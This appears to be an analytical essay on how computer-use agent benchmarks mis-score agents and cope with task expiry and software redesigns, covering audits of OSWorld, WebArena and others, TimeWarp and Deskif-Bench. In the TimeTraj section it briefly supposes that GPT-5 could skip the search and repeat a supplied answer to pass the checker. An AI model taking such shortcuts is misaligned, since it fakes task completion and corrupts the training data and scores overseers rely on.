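The *Online-Mind2Web* log shows 6 replacements in April 2025, 36 on 3 November 2025 and 10 more by 2 January 2026. Three tasks needed replacing twice, so the 52 replacements affected 49 tasks, or about 16% of the test. The maintainers try to replace each task with one on the same website that takes a person a similar number of steps.

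Without replacements, a perfect agent would score only 83.7% if nobody could do the 49 original tasks any more, and readers would mistake the missing 16 points for a weakness of the agent. As with OSWorld's live tasks, keeping the same task list would not have kept the test constant.

The replacements can't fully explain the progress since 2025. Even if Operator had failed all 49 of the replaced tasks and would pass every replacement, its score would rise from 61.3% to 77.7%, still almost 20 points below the current leaders. But the replacements could affect smaller differences between agents. The number of human steps is only a rough measure of difficulty, and more than half of Operator's errors involved filters and sorting, so a new task with the same number of clicks but no filter could well be easier. The top agent leads by a single task, and one such swap could erase that lead.

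Anyone comparing an old agent with a new one can limit the comparison to the 251 tasks that had not changed by January 2026 and report the full score separately. This is fairly simple because replacement tasks carry a date in their identifiers, and the OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State team behind the test, publishes human verdicts for individual tasks.

The maintainers also plan to revise the simple tasks once agents reach the top of the scale. This would deliberately make the test harder instead of keeping its difficulty the same. Scores from before and after the revision would not be comparable, so the revised test should get a new name, as OSWorld did after its repair.

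## An audit of 150 recorded failures

The OSWorld and Mind2Web reviews counted faulty tasks, not wrong scores, and an agent can fail a faulty task through its own mistakes. In July 2026, Dong and seven colleagues instead examined 150 attempts that five tests had marked as failed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, they assessed whether the agent was to blame for each failure.

### The sample and the reviewers

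Of the attempts, 57 come from three agents' runs on the repaired version of OSWorld. The other 93 are web attempts that Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) recorded on four tests and released in *AgentRewardBench*.

WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop, a discussion forum, a map and a GitLab site for software projects. Its checkers compare the agent's answer, the page address or the page's contents with stored values. VisualWebArena works similarly but adds a classified-ads site and tasks that depend on images, such as buying the television with the widest bezel. WorkArena consists of office tasks in ServiceNow, a business program for IT and personnel departments, and its checkers look up specific records and fields. AssistantBench gives the agent research questions to answer on the open web and compares each answer with a reference answer.

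Dong and colleagues shuffled the failed attempts with a fixed random seed and drew 158, taking from each agent in turn so that no single agent would dominate the sample. They set eight aside to refine their labelling instructions. The web agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, all from 2024 or early 2025.

Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, then independently judged every attempt using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Each model had to label the attempt a genuine failure, a false failure, a broken task or unclear, and name the cause of any genuine failure.

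Two groups of people labelled 104 of the attempts without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 attempts on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus 30 chosen at random from the rest. If the two groups agreed, their label was final. Otherwise, a majority vote decided. The remaining 46 attempts kept the label the models had agreed on.

### How many verdicts were wrong

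The audit found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). False failures made up 10.7% of all the audited verdicts (6.7% to 16.6%) and broken tasks 4.7% (2.3% to 9.3%). Another 3.3% remained unclear. The table's intervals for individual tests use the same formula.

| Test | Failures audited | False failures | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts (95% interval) |
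|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% (10–29%) |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% (10–42%) |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% (5–32%) |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% (0–14%) |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% (10–42%) |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% (10–22%) |

These intervals account for sampling error but not for disagreement between reviewers, which was considerable. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, Claude Sonnet marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each marked 13.5%, and the other human group marked 20.2%. This set exaggerates the disagreement because it contains all the cases the models disagreed on, but the real uncertainty must still be wider than the table shows.

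Lù and colleagues' own experts had labeled the full collection, and their published rates imply that about 24% of WebArena's recorded failures and 15% of VisualWebArena's were really successes. These figures are close to the audit's, which is somewhat reassuring. But both sets of reviewers looked at the same agents, so the agreement supports the labels and tells us little about other agents.

### Why the tests differ

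WebArena and AssistantBench have the same share of wrong verdicts, but for opposite reasons. WebArena's websites don't change unless somebody changes them, and none of its 23 failures came from a broken task. All five wrong verdicts were right answers that the checker rejected. In one, the agent correctly listed the five posts, out of the top ten in a books forum, that recommended a single book. Lù and colleagues describe another case, in which the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park, and failed because the checker accepted only the words "Acadia National Park".

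AssistantBench had no false failures in the sample, but five of its tasks had become impossible for the agents. One agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo, tried Google, and ran into a CAPTCHA. Lù and colleagues had already made DuckDuckGo the starting page because the original search engine blocked automated browsers.

OSWorld had both faults. Its checkers rejected eight valid solutions because they used methods the checkers didn't cover. It also included an impossible task about the computer's battery percentage. Linux lists batteries in the folder /sys/class/power_supply, which was empty on OSWorld's virtual machine because the machine had no battery. No update had caused the problem, and one careful attempt at the task before release would probably have revealed it.

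WorkArena had the best result, with no wrong verdicts in 24 attempts. Its checkers look up a record, which avoids disputes about wording because a field either holds the required value or doesn't. But 24 attempts are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%, and the experts in AgentRewardBench found some false failures. WorkArena's checkers recognised 91.9% of the attempts those experts labelled successful, compared with only 38.5% for WorkArena++, a harder set of tasks in the same software. Record checks can evidently go wrong too when a task has many parts.

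### Correcting a score of 60%

Suppose an agent scores 60% on a test with 100 tasks, so it has 40 recorded failures. If 15.3% of those failures (6.1 tasks) are wrongly recorded, counting them as successes raises the score to 66.1%. The ends of the interval around 15.3% give scores of 64.2% and 68.8%.

But this counts broken tasks as successes, although the agent didn't complete them. A better correction adds only the false failures (10.7% of 40, or 4.3 tasks) to the successes and removes the broken tasks (4.7% of 40, or 1.9 tasks) from the total. The score is then 64.3 out of 98.1, or 65.5%.

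Even that is not a proper correction, because Dong and colleagues audited no successes. Lù and colleagues had experts audit successes, and the experts rejected 16.2% of those that the official web checkers had recorded. If the same share of our agent's 60 successes were wrong, it would lose 9.7 tasks and its corrected score would be 55.6%, below the original. I wouldn't trust that number either, since the error rate comes from weaker agents on other tests, but it shows that even the direction of the correction is uncertain.

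The share of recorded failures that are false also depends on how good the agent is. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the checkers for 10 of them reject every correct attempt. If those 10 are no harder than the rest, an agent that can do 20% of the tasks will have about 82 recorded failures, of which two are false. An agent that can do 90% will have 19, of which nine are false. With the same checkers, the share of false failures rises from 2% to 47%. A rate measured on agents from early 2025 therefore doesn't directly apply to the much stronger agents of late 2026.

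A newer audit points to a lower rate of wrongly recorded failures on WebArena's tasks, though its agent did not score especially well. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 selected WebArena tasks in four set-ups, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps. Human reviewers overturned 47 of the 468 recorded failures, or 10%, which raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 points. The reviewers did not re-examine the recorded successes, so those gains may be too large.

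Corrections are even riskier when they are used to compare two agents. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Qwen2.5-VL on 300 tasks from AgentRewardBench. Claude led by 10.67 points according to the human experts, but by only 0.67 according to the official checkers. Recounting the same share of each agent's failures as successes would not recover the 10.67-point lead.

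Correcting each agent's score separately can also make the estimated gap between two agents less accurate. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model judge had underestimated both agents' scores by about six points, so the gap between them was nearly right. Separate corrections brought both scores closer to the official checkers' results but left one slightly too low and the other too high. The error in the gap grew from less than one point to almost seven. Wang and colleagues recommend labelling both agents' attempts on a random sample of tasks and estimating the gap directly.

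### WebArena Verified: the same websites with better checkers

Preventing WebArena's false failures requires fixing its checkers. Freezing the websites wouldn't help, because changes to the sites didn't cause these failures. El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues fixed the checkers in *WebArena Verified* (2025), which keeps the original sites. They audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired checks that did not match the task. For tasks that change something on a site, they check the stored data directly.

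They also replaced substring matching, which tests whether a required phrase appears somewhere in the answer. The new checkers convert each answer to a standard form based on the expected type of value. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives the example of an agent that reports monthly order counts and writes "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The checker converts the abbreviations to full month names before comparing the answer with the reference.

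Better checkers also catch false successes. Under the old rules, an agent that had to retrieve data could pass just by opening the right page. Substring matching can likewise pass a rambling answer that contains the required phrase but is wrong. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports that 176 WebArena tasks were checked for required phrases and only 45 for an exact match. It replaced both kinds of check with a majority vote of five model judges. That may well be an improvement, but the resulting score isn't directly comparable with scores from the original checkers.

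WebArena Verified reduced false failures by about 11% on the one baseline agent that El Hattami and colleagues tested. The improvement is modest if that is a relative reduction, since nearly nine in ten false failures remained, but much larger if it means 11 percentage points. A test on one agent also can't show whether WebArena Verified changes how agents rank, though it could well do so. Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than GPT-4o under WebArena's original checkers, by 29.5% to 25.6%, while Lù and colleagues' experts put GPT-4o ahead by 42.3% to 33.3%.

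The public release checks changes less directly than the paper's description suggests. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* explains that the released checker inspects the requests the browser sent and the status codes that came back. Moving a button doesn't affect the check if the button still sends the same request, and researchers can regrade old runs without restarting the websites. But the checker can't confirm what text appeared on the page. It might also reject an agent that made the right change by another route, such as the site's programming interface, because the request would look different.

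Even frozen websites need upkeep. *Web$hell* (2026) could run only 789 of the 812 verified tasks because it could not download the Wikipedia files the other 23 needed.

Newer tests also have weak checkers. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a 2026 test of professional work. In 27 of them, the checker accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. One checker accepted an analysis in which the auditors had replaced patients' survival times with random numbers.

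### What the agents got wrong

After removing the wrong and unclear verdicts, Dong and colleagues had 122 genuine failures. They classified each by the earliest mistake that caused the attempt to fail.

| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and feedback | 48 | 39.3% |
| Planning and following the instruction | 43 | 35.2% |
| Carrying out an action | 17 | 13.9% |
| Ambiguous | 8 | 6.6% |
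| Other | 6 | 4.9% |

Only nine failures, or 7.4%, came from choosing the wrong place or control on the screen. In by far the largest group, with 36 failures, the agent repeated an action without noticing that it had no effect. In WorkArena, one agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen continued to show "No Results".

Repetition counts as a planning failure if the agent can't think of an alternative, and as a feedback failure if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that the last action did nothing. These are hard to tell apart in a recording, and the two model judges agreed only moderately on the causes, so the exact split is uncertain. It is safer to combine the two kinds of repetition, which together account for 56 of the 122 failures (46%).

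Gan and colleagues found much the same with GPT-5.5. They attributed 32 of 102 failures to scrolling up and down without finding new information. Loops, which include this scrolling as well as repeated actions, repeated searches and circular navigation, caused 43% of the failures.

Misplaced clicks may be more common in agents that have to point at pixels. The web agents in AgentRewardBench worked with numbered page elements, which makes it harder to miss a button. The repetition is worrying because an agent that doesn't check the result may keep making a familiar click after a software update has made it useless.

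Dong and colleagues suggest that searching recordings for repeated actions between identical screens would be an easy way to find many of these loops. They have not tested this method, and it would need to allow for pages that load slowly.

### What gets lost without screenshots

An audit like this requires saved evidence. To measure the screenshots' effect, Dong and colleagues removed them and had the two models judge the attempts again. GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts, and the number of false failures it detected fell from 14 to 8. Claude Sonnet changed 13 verdicts, and its number fell from 10 to 6. Without screenshots, each model missed about 40% of the checker errors it had found with them, and those errors would have stayed in the record as failures by the agent.

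Screenshots don't always show whether an agent succeeded, though. Wang and colleagues examined a VisualWebArena task that asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. Qwen2.5-VL opened the second product in the first row, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened the right one. The researchers gave a model judge each agent's log and final screenshot. The judge passed both agents when it had to guess the likely outcome and failed both when it had to find proof of success. Earlier screenshots didn't help because the requested position was off the screen. The judge told the two agents apart only after the researchers added saved page-layout data showing each product's position and where its link led.

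## TimeWarp: the same web tasks on six generations of web design

On a live website, the effect of a redesign is hard to separate from the effects of expired tasks and outdated checkers. TimeWarp, which Ishmam and Marino built at the University of Utah, changes a website's design but keeps the contents, the goals and the checker the same.

### Three sites with six designs each

TimeWarp has an encyclopedia with articles from Simple English Wikipedia, a news site with articles from Wikinews, and a shop with about 1.18 million products from Amazon. Each site has six interchangeable front ends that display the same stored data. Versions 1 to 5 follow the history of web design. For example, the encyclopedia goes from Wikipedia's 2001 look in version 1 to its 2023–25 look in version 5. Version 6 is a minimal design that doesn't belong to any period.

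TimeWarp has 231 goals. Some are simple look-ups, such as how many sound bars cost less than $150. Others need more than one site, such as finding the vegetables that the encyclopedia lists as sources of vitamin K and checking whether the shop sells them. Every goal is used on all six versions, which makes 1,386 tasks. Of the 231 goals, 128 are for training and 103 for testing.

TimeWarp's versions differ in what the sites can do as well as in how they look. In the 2001 encyclopedia, search finds only exact matches, the search box is at the bottom of the page, and long articles have no table of contents. Later versions move the box to the top, suggest titles as the user types, and add a table of contents. Version 5 of the news site hides its search box behind an icon, which the agent has to click before it can type. Version 5 of the shop shows pop-up advertisements. The three oldest versions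 of the shop put product details on separate pages, while versions 4 and 5 put them in tabs on a single page.

The page code changes too, from the table layouts of the early web to modern HTML, so an agent that reads the page as text also gets different input. In the shop, the average size of the accessibility tree ranges from 769 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) in the minimal version 6 to 3,069. That is a fourfold difference, but among the five historical designs the difference is only twofold. The encyclopedia's trees hardly vary in size.

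The checker reads only the agent's final message, so none of the six designs can break it. This avoids the problem that OSWorld and Mind2Web-Live had with checks on page elements, but it also lets an agent pass by guessing the answer. For shopping tasks, the site computes a confirmation code from the product and its options, and the agent must report that code. At first GPT-5 judged the answers. Ishmam and Marino later wrote fixed rules for 229 of the 231 goals and tested each rule on correct answers and near misses.

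### Text and screenshots

Ishmam and Marino first tested small open models without training them on TimeWarp. The table gives results for two models that can work from either text or images. Each cell gives the model's average success rate, followed by the scores on its worst and best versions.

| What the agent sees | Qwen-3 VL 8B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Page code | 24.3% (20.4–27.8) | 15.3% (12.6–19.7) |
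| Accessibility tree | 23.0% (19.4–27.5) | 18.3% (15.2–21.7) |
| Screenshot with numbered boxes | 11.9% (2.6–21.4) | 11.0% (7.4–14.8) |
| Bare screenshot | 0.6% (0.3–1.3) | 8.8% (8.1–10.7) |

With numbered boxes, Qwen-3 VL 8B scored 2.6% on version 1 and 21.4% on version 4, a spread of 18.8 points. The spread was smaller with text input, at 7.4 points for page code and 8.1 points for the accessibility tree.

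Much of the spread with text could be chance. Each version's score comes from 309 attempts, three at each of the 103 test goals. If an agent had a 20% chance of success on every attempt, the standard error of each score would be √(0.2 × 0.8 / 309), or about 2.3 points. The best and worst of six scores would then typically be about six points apart even if all six designs were identical, but chance can't explain a spread of 18.8 points. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which is only roughly true.

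A screenshot shows only the part of the page that fits in the window, whereas the accessibility tree also lists controls further down. This probably explains some of the trouble with the 2001 encyclopedia, where several vision models never found the search box and kept clicking on things that weren't controls. The cause is less clear for the oldest shop, where the vision models averaged under 3% with numbered boxes, compared with about 20% on version 4.

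These results go against Sager and colleagues' suspicion that text-based agents are more brittle than image-based ones, but the evidence comes mostly from one family of models. The "thinking" variant of Qwen-3 VL 8B, which reasons at length before it acts, also varied a lot with numbered boxes, from 1.3% to 12.3%. Gemma's spread with numbered boxes was 7.4 points, barely more than its spread with text. The tasks also suit text, since images help with only 59 of the 231 goals.

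The bare-screenshot scores look stable, in Qwen's case because they are almost zero. They are this low partly because TimeWarp's actions refer to controls by number, and a bare screenshot doesn't show the numbers. Agents that click on screen positions, like those in OSWorld's screenshot rankings, might do much better, but TimeWarp's list of actions doesn't include clicking by position. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the most common kind of screenshot agent copes with a redesign.

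People scored 97.1% (100 of the 103 test goals) on every version. The scores are identical partly because participants tried each task once on a randomly chosen version, then repeated only the failed tasks and some of the harder ones on all six. A task that somebody solved easily on one version presumably counted as solved on the others. Even so, the result shows that the old designs don't make the goals impossible, and that most of the agents' failures come from the agents' own limitations.

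### Training on one version or several

The next experiments used trajectory fine-tuning. GPT-5 completed the training tasks, and the small models learned to imitate its recorded attempts from the accessibility tree. In the main method, they learned to reproduce everything GPT-5 wrote at each step, including its reasoning, plan and notes as well as its action.

The table shows the results for Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model.

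| Trained on | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |
| All six | 39.8% | 35.6% | 40.8% | 36.6% | 34.9% | 38.5% |

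(Ishmam and Marino also give 17.1% for the untrained model on version 5, but 18.8% fits the average they report.)

Training on version 1 alone raised the score on version 1 by one percentage point, about three attempts in 309. On versions 3 to 6 the model did worse than before training, and on version 5 its score roughly halved. Training on version 5 also brought little gain on version 5 itself, and it hurt most on version 1, where the score fell from 22.0% to 13.6%. In both cases the model lost a good deal on the designs least like the one it was trained on.

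The model trained on versions 1 to 5 scored 29.7% on version 6, which was not in its training data. That is 6.7 percentage points higher than the untrained model and 1.5 points below the trained model's average of 31.2% on versions 1 to 5. This is the study's best evidence that training on several designs prepares an agent for a new one.

However, training on five versions also took about five times as many recordings. Ishmam and Marino found that scores rose steadily as they added recordings from all the versions, so some of the benefit may come from having more recordings. When they added recordings from version 6 alone, scores soon stopped rising, but in that test the model learned only GPT-5's actions, not its reasoning. A fair test would train two models the same way on the same number of recordings, one from a single design and the other from five.

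The other two text models don't follow the same pattern. Llama-3.1 8B scored 1% or less on every version before training, and 26.2% on version 6 after training on the other five. But after training on version 1 alone, it scored almost the same on version 4 (17.8%) as on version 1 (18.1%), so its performance did not decline steadily as the designs became more modern. Training the thinking variant of Qwen-3 4B on version 1 halved its score on that same version, from 29.1% to 14.6%, which a change of design can't explain. After training on the other five versions, it scored 27.9% on version 6, slightly below its untrained 29.5%. So two of the three models improved on the design left out of their training.

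### What plain imitation shows

Ishmam and Marino also tried the usual form of imitation, in which the student learns only the teacher's actions. The overall scores don't show that training on a single version is fragile, although they present the results as evidence of this. After this training on version 6, Qwen-3 4B scored between 17.5% and 23.0% on the six versions. That 5.5-point spread is close to the untrained model's 4.6, and chance alone could produce either. The model did best on version 4 and scored only 18.1% on version 6, so there is no sign that it had specialized in the design it trained on.

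Version 5 of the news site, where the agent has to click an icon before it can search, is an exception. After plain imitation on version 6, the three text models averaged only about 5% there, compared with more than 20% on the site's other versions. This failure is hard to see in the overall average because the news site accounts for only about a fifth of the test goals. Apart from this case, the argument against single-version training depends on the tests with held-out versions.

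Training on more designs did not help plain imitation either. With plain imitation, Qwen-3 4B averaged 19.5% when trained on version 6 and 18.5% when trained on all six versions. The variety helped only when the model also learned to reproduce GPT-5's reasoning, plans and notes.

The researchers also measure the flip rate, the share of goals that an agent solves on at least one version and fails on at least one other. Training on all six versions with the full method lowered Qwen-3 4B's flip rate from 75.3% to 63.8%. Ishmam and Marino treat a flipped goal as a sign that the version caused the failure, but luck also produces flips. An agent with a 20% chance of success on every task, and one attempt per version, would have a flip rate of 1 − 0.8⁶ − 0.2⁶, or 74%, even if the design made no difference to it. The untrained model's flip rate is therefore weak evidence of a version effect. The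 fall after training is more persuasive, because an agent with a 38% chance of success on every task would have a flip rate of about 94%, well above the measured 63.8%.

### A mathematical argument for more versions

Ishmam and Marino also give a proof, which they checked by computer, of why more designs should help. Suppose a model trains on k designs with M recorded steps from each. Its loss measures how badly it predicts the teacher's responses. With high probability,

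loss on a new design ≤ training loss + C/√(kM) + C/√k

where C is a constant that depends on the largest possible loss, the number of possible models and the chosen level of probability.

Any new recordings shrink the middle term, but the last term shrinks only when the recordings cover new designs. Going from one design to five reduces the last term to 1/√5, or about 45%, of its original size.

The proof assumes that designs are independent random draws from one large pool, but real redesigns usually build on earlier designs, and a company may adopt a fashion that couldn't be predicted from its old site. For a real language model, the constant in the formula is too large for the formula to predict an actual loss, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher success rate. The proof gives a reason to expect that variety helps, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

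### How one plan produces six recordings

Recording a human demonstration for every task on every version would be slow, and each redesign would require another round. Ishmam and Marino instead save a plan for each task and let a strong model work out the clicks. They call the method TimeTraj, and it has five steps:

1. **Draft.** GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 together write a plan from the goal and its correct answer.
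2. **Edit.** A person uses one version of the site to correct the plan and add checkpoints, and leaves out anything that applies only to that version.
3. **Run.** GPT-5 follows the plan on each of the six versions. At each step it reads the accessibility tree and chooses an action, up to a limit of 30 steps.
4. **Filter.** The checker marks the final answers, and the researchers discard failed attempts.
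5. **Train.** The small model learns from the remaining recordings.

In one example, the agent has to find out whether the encyclopedia mentions biophysics in its biology article, its physics article, both or neither. The plan is to type "Biology" in the search box and press Enter, look through the sections on branches and related pages, do the same for "Physics", and report the answer.

A recorded action, by contrast, might be "type Biology into control 26". In another version of the site, control 26 could be a link to the home page. If the search box is hidden behind an icon, the recording also lacks the click that opens it. The plan still works because it refers to the search box by its purpose, and GPT-5 finds the box on each version.

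A plan can still fail if a redesign removes something it relies on. If the encyclopedia dropped its lists of related pages, somebody would have to edit the biophysics plan. The plans also contain the answers. The last step of the biophysics plan, for example, is to reply "Biology". This works in TimeWarp because the contents never change, but on a live shopping site the price in a plan could be out of date within a day. GPT-5 could also skip the search and repeat the answer it was given. The checker would pass that attempt, and the student model would learn to answer without searching.

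GPT-5 completed 757 of the 768 training tasks (98.57%) using plans that people had edited. In a small trial without human editing, the method succeeded 60–70% of the time. On a sample of 20 goals, people spent an average of 27 seconds per goal editing plans, compared with almost two minutes recording demonstrations themselves.

### Where the gain came from

Training on the recordings from all six versions raised Qwen-3 4B's average from 20.4% to 37.7%. The largest gain, from 18.6% to 49.8%, was on tasks that need several sites. Llama-3.1 8B went from nearly 0% to 27.0%.

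The 37.7% measures how well the models handle new goals on familiar designs, since all six designs were in the training data. The test on the held-out version measures how well an agent handles an unfamiliar design, and there the score rose from 23.0% to 29.7%.

Most of the rise to 37.7% seems to come from GPT-5's written reasoning. Training the model to imitate only the actions on all six versions gave 18.5%, so adding the reasoning, plans and notes roughly doubled the score. When the researchers added one of these at a time on version 6, the plans helped most. That makes sense for tasks with many steps, because a model that has written down its next steps is less likely to lose its place.

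The full method did not help the thinking variant of Qwen-3 4B, whose average fell slightly from 28.8% to 27.4%. Ishmam and Marino suggest that imitating GPT-5's style may interfere with how the model already reasons. If so, the method may be less useful for current agents, most of which reason before they act.

### Training on one version after another

When a website is redesigned, a developer may want to update an agent that worked on the old design. The simplest approach is to continue training the agent on recordings from the new design. Ishmam and Marino tried this with Qwen-3 4B and Llama-3.1 8B, training them first on version 6 and then on version 1. Afterwards, both did significantly worse on version 6.

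Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training on the new recordings changes the same weights that the model used for the old design, and nothing in those recordings trains it to keep its old skills. Training on other websites can have a similar effect. Ishmam and Marino found that models trained on WebArena tasks before the TimeWarp tasks did worse on TimeWarp than models trained without the WebArena tasks.

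Forgetting may not explain the whole drop on version 6, though. In the held-out tests, training on version 1 lowered Qwen-3 4B's score on version 6 from 23.0% to 12.9%, although the model had no version 6 training to forget. The experiment also went from a minimal modern design to one from around 2000, the reverse of what a developer would face. The drop is still a good reason to keep the old recordings and mix them with the new ones, at least until continual learning methods improve.

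### How much this says about real redesigns

Ishmam and Marino rebuilt the old designs using coding agents and archived pages. The archive had no article pages from Wikipedia's 2001 design, so they inferred how those pages looked from the home page. Measurements of the page code confirm that the versions follow real trends in web design, such as the move away from table layouts, but can't show that the rebuilt sites behave exactly like the originals.

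A bigger problem is the size of the changes, since an agent in use today won't have to deal with Wikipedia returning to its 2001 design. The step from version 4 to version 5 is closer to what it might face. On that step, Qwen-3 VL 8B fell from 21.4% to 14.2% using screenshots with numbered boxes and from 27.5% to 19.4% using the text of the accessibility tree, so text held up no better than the marked screenshots did. Even this step isn't a redesign of the same site in every case, because version 4 of the shop imitates Amazon and version 5 imitates Temu.

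The models are also small and weak by the standards of late 2026. Ishmam and Marino chose open models because training required access to the weights. GPT-5 appears only as the teacher and uses plans based on the correct answers, so its 98.57% isn't a test score. Neither the paper nor the project's website reports how a frontier model does on the six versions without this help. A model that averaged close to the human score of 97.1% across all six versions couldn't vary much between them, so the spreads in TimeWarp may greatly overstate the problem for the best agents. A high score on one familiar design wouldn't prove this, but running the 103 test goals on all six versions would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

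A newer test, *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026), makes much smaller changes. It uses six mock Russian-language websites and can replace a single control, for example a pop-up calendar with a plain date field, without changing the goal or the checker. The test has 65 original tasks and 87 variants, 82 of which change exactly one control. Emelyanov and colleagues ran 24 combinations of models and agent software on the full set but did not publish separate scores for the originals and the variants, so the results don't yet show how much a changed control matters. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) runs the same tasks on successive real releases of desktop applications instead of invented designs.

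## Deskif-Bench: the same desktop tasks on four releases of each application

In October 2026, *A Decade in a Day* introduced Deskif-Bench, a test with 255 tasks in six desktop programs: LibreOffice Writer (word processing), LibreOffice Impress (presentations), Inkscape (drawing), Blender (3D modelling), QGIS (mapping) and FreeCAD (design). Agents attempt each task on four real releases of the program, with the same instruction, starting files, time limit and checker.

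In this experiment, scores were higher on the newest release than on the oldest every time, although most of the evidence so far suggests that scores fall as software is updated.

### How one checker serves four releases

The checker examines only the file the agent saved, not the program. It tests the contents against fixed rules or, if the result is a picture, compares pixels within a set tolerance. If the task is to colour a map in income bands, for example, a checker of this kind can read the boundaries between the bands from the saved project, so it doesn't matter which functions a release offers or whether the agent set the bands one at a time or all at once.

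The team took 102 of the tasks from OSWorld and a similar test, OpenComputer. An AI model wrote the other 153 from official tutorials and community discussions. It also had to produce a correct file and a checker for each one, and it could use aids that the tested agents didn't get, such as a separate code library for building 3D shapes. The team then confirmed that every checker accepted the correct file and rejected versions with relevant errors.

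That last step is better at catching lax checkers than overly strict ones, because a checker needs to accept just one correct file to pass. This could matter when releases store the same thing differently. In FreeCAD 0.21, designers keep a reusable measurement in a named spreadsheet cell, whereas FreeCAD 1.0 has a dedicated object for such values. A checker that looked in only one of those places would favour one release.

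Checking files also limits what the test can cover. The team left out the older tests' tasks whose results aren't recorded in a saved file, such as setting the zoom to 150%, restoring Impress's slide panel or placing the cursor in a particular paragraph. A redesign is likely to disrupt tasks of just this kind.

### Twelve comparisons, twelve wins for the newest release

Deskif-Bench tested two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, in the same open-source agent software, OpenCode. The models wrote and ran code that called the program's own functions through the programming interface each release provides, without seeing a screen. Each model had three attempts at each task and got credit if any attempt passed.

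Haiku and DeepSeek both scored higher on the newest release than on the oldest in all six applications. The largest gains were in QGIS, where Haiku rose from 33% to 65% and DeepSeek from 41% to 69%. In Impress, Haiku rose from 33% to 52% and DeepSeek from 40% to 58%.

If the release made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, 12 wins out of 12 would happen about once in 4,000 experiments. But both models attempted the same tasks, so their results aren't independent. Counting each application once gives a chance of one in 64, which is still fairly good evidence of a real effect. The gains on individual applications are less certain, though Haiku solved 17 more of the 54 QGIS tasks on the newest release, which is hard to put down to luck. In Impress, each model solved nine more of the 48 tasks.

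On QGIS, changing the release affected Haiku's score more than switching to a much stronger model did. Haiku scored 32 points higher on QGIS 3.44, the newest release in the test, than on 3.10. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.8% on 3.44, 13 points above Haiku. The team did not run Opus on the older releases, so it may depend less on the release than the two smaller models do.

Best-of-three scores also overstate how often an agent would succeed for a user, who usually gets one attempt and has no checker to pick the best of several. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 66% of tasks under best-of-three scoring.

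### The QGIS map

One QGIS task is to make a map that colours countries by GDP, in bands of a fixed width. In version 3.10, the agent had to work out eleven bands itself and then build the map's style through a long chain of low-level calls, many of them poorly described. It failed after 33 turns and 662,000 input tokens, where a turn is one reply from the model, usually with code to run.

QGIS 3.44 has an operation that takes the width of a band and produces all the bands. The same agent solved the task in 11 turns with 36,000 input tokens. Tokens fell much further than turns because the model processes the whole conversation again at every turn, so later turns use more tokens than earlier ones.

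According to QGIS's *QgsClassificationFixedInterval Class Reference*, this operation has existed since version 3.26, which came out between the second and third releases in the experiment. The example therefore shows the benefit of a new function, but not what happens when an update moves or renames a function that an agent already uses.

### What made newer releases easier

*A Decade in a Day* attributes the gains to two properties of the newer interfaces and identifies a third that hardly improved.

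The first is discoverability, which means an agent can find an operation while the program is running and can tell from its description how to call it. For example, an agent that lists the objects in a FreeCAD design will find the dedicated object for measurements. QGIS's function descriptions grew by an average of 20% between versions 3.10 and 3.44, with more detail on parameters and more examples.

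The second is granularity, which means having operations close to what the user wants done. QGIS's toolbox grew from 272 operations to 440 over the four releases. Checking shapes on a map for missing corner points once required a loop through every corner of every shape, and now takes one call. After Inkscape added proper support for multi-page documents, an export of several pages went from 101 turns and 1.8 million input tokens to 30 turns and 119,000 tokens.

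The averages are less consistent than these examples suggest. The table shows how the number of turns spent exploring the interface and the number of operations per task changed from the oldest release to the newest.

| Application | Exploration, Haiku | Exploration, DeepSeek | Operations, Haiku | Operations, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QGIS | 0% | −31% | −30% | +4% |
| Blender | −84% | −68% | 0% | −20% |
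| Inkscape | −3% | −8% | −8% | −14% |
| FreeCAD | +3% | −24% | +1% | −4% |
| Writer | −12% | +28% | −5% | +6% |
| Impress | +5% | −25% | −9% | −8% |

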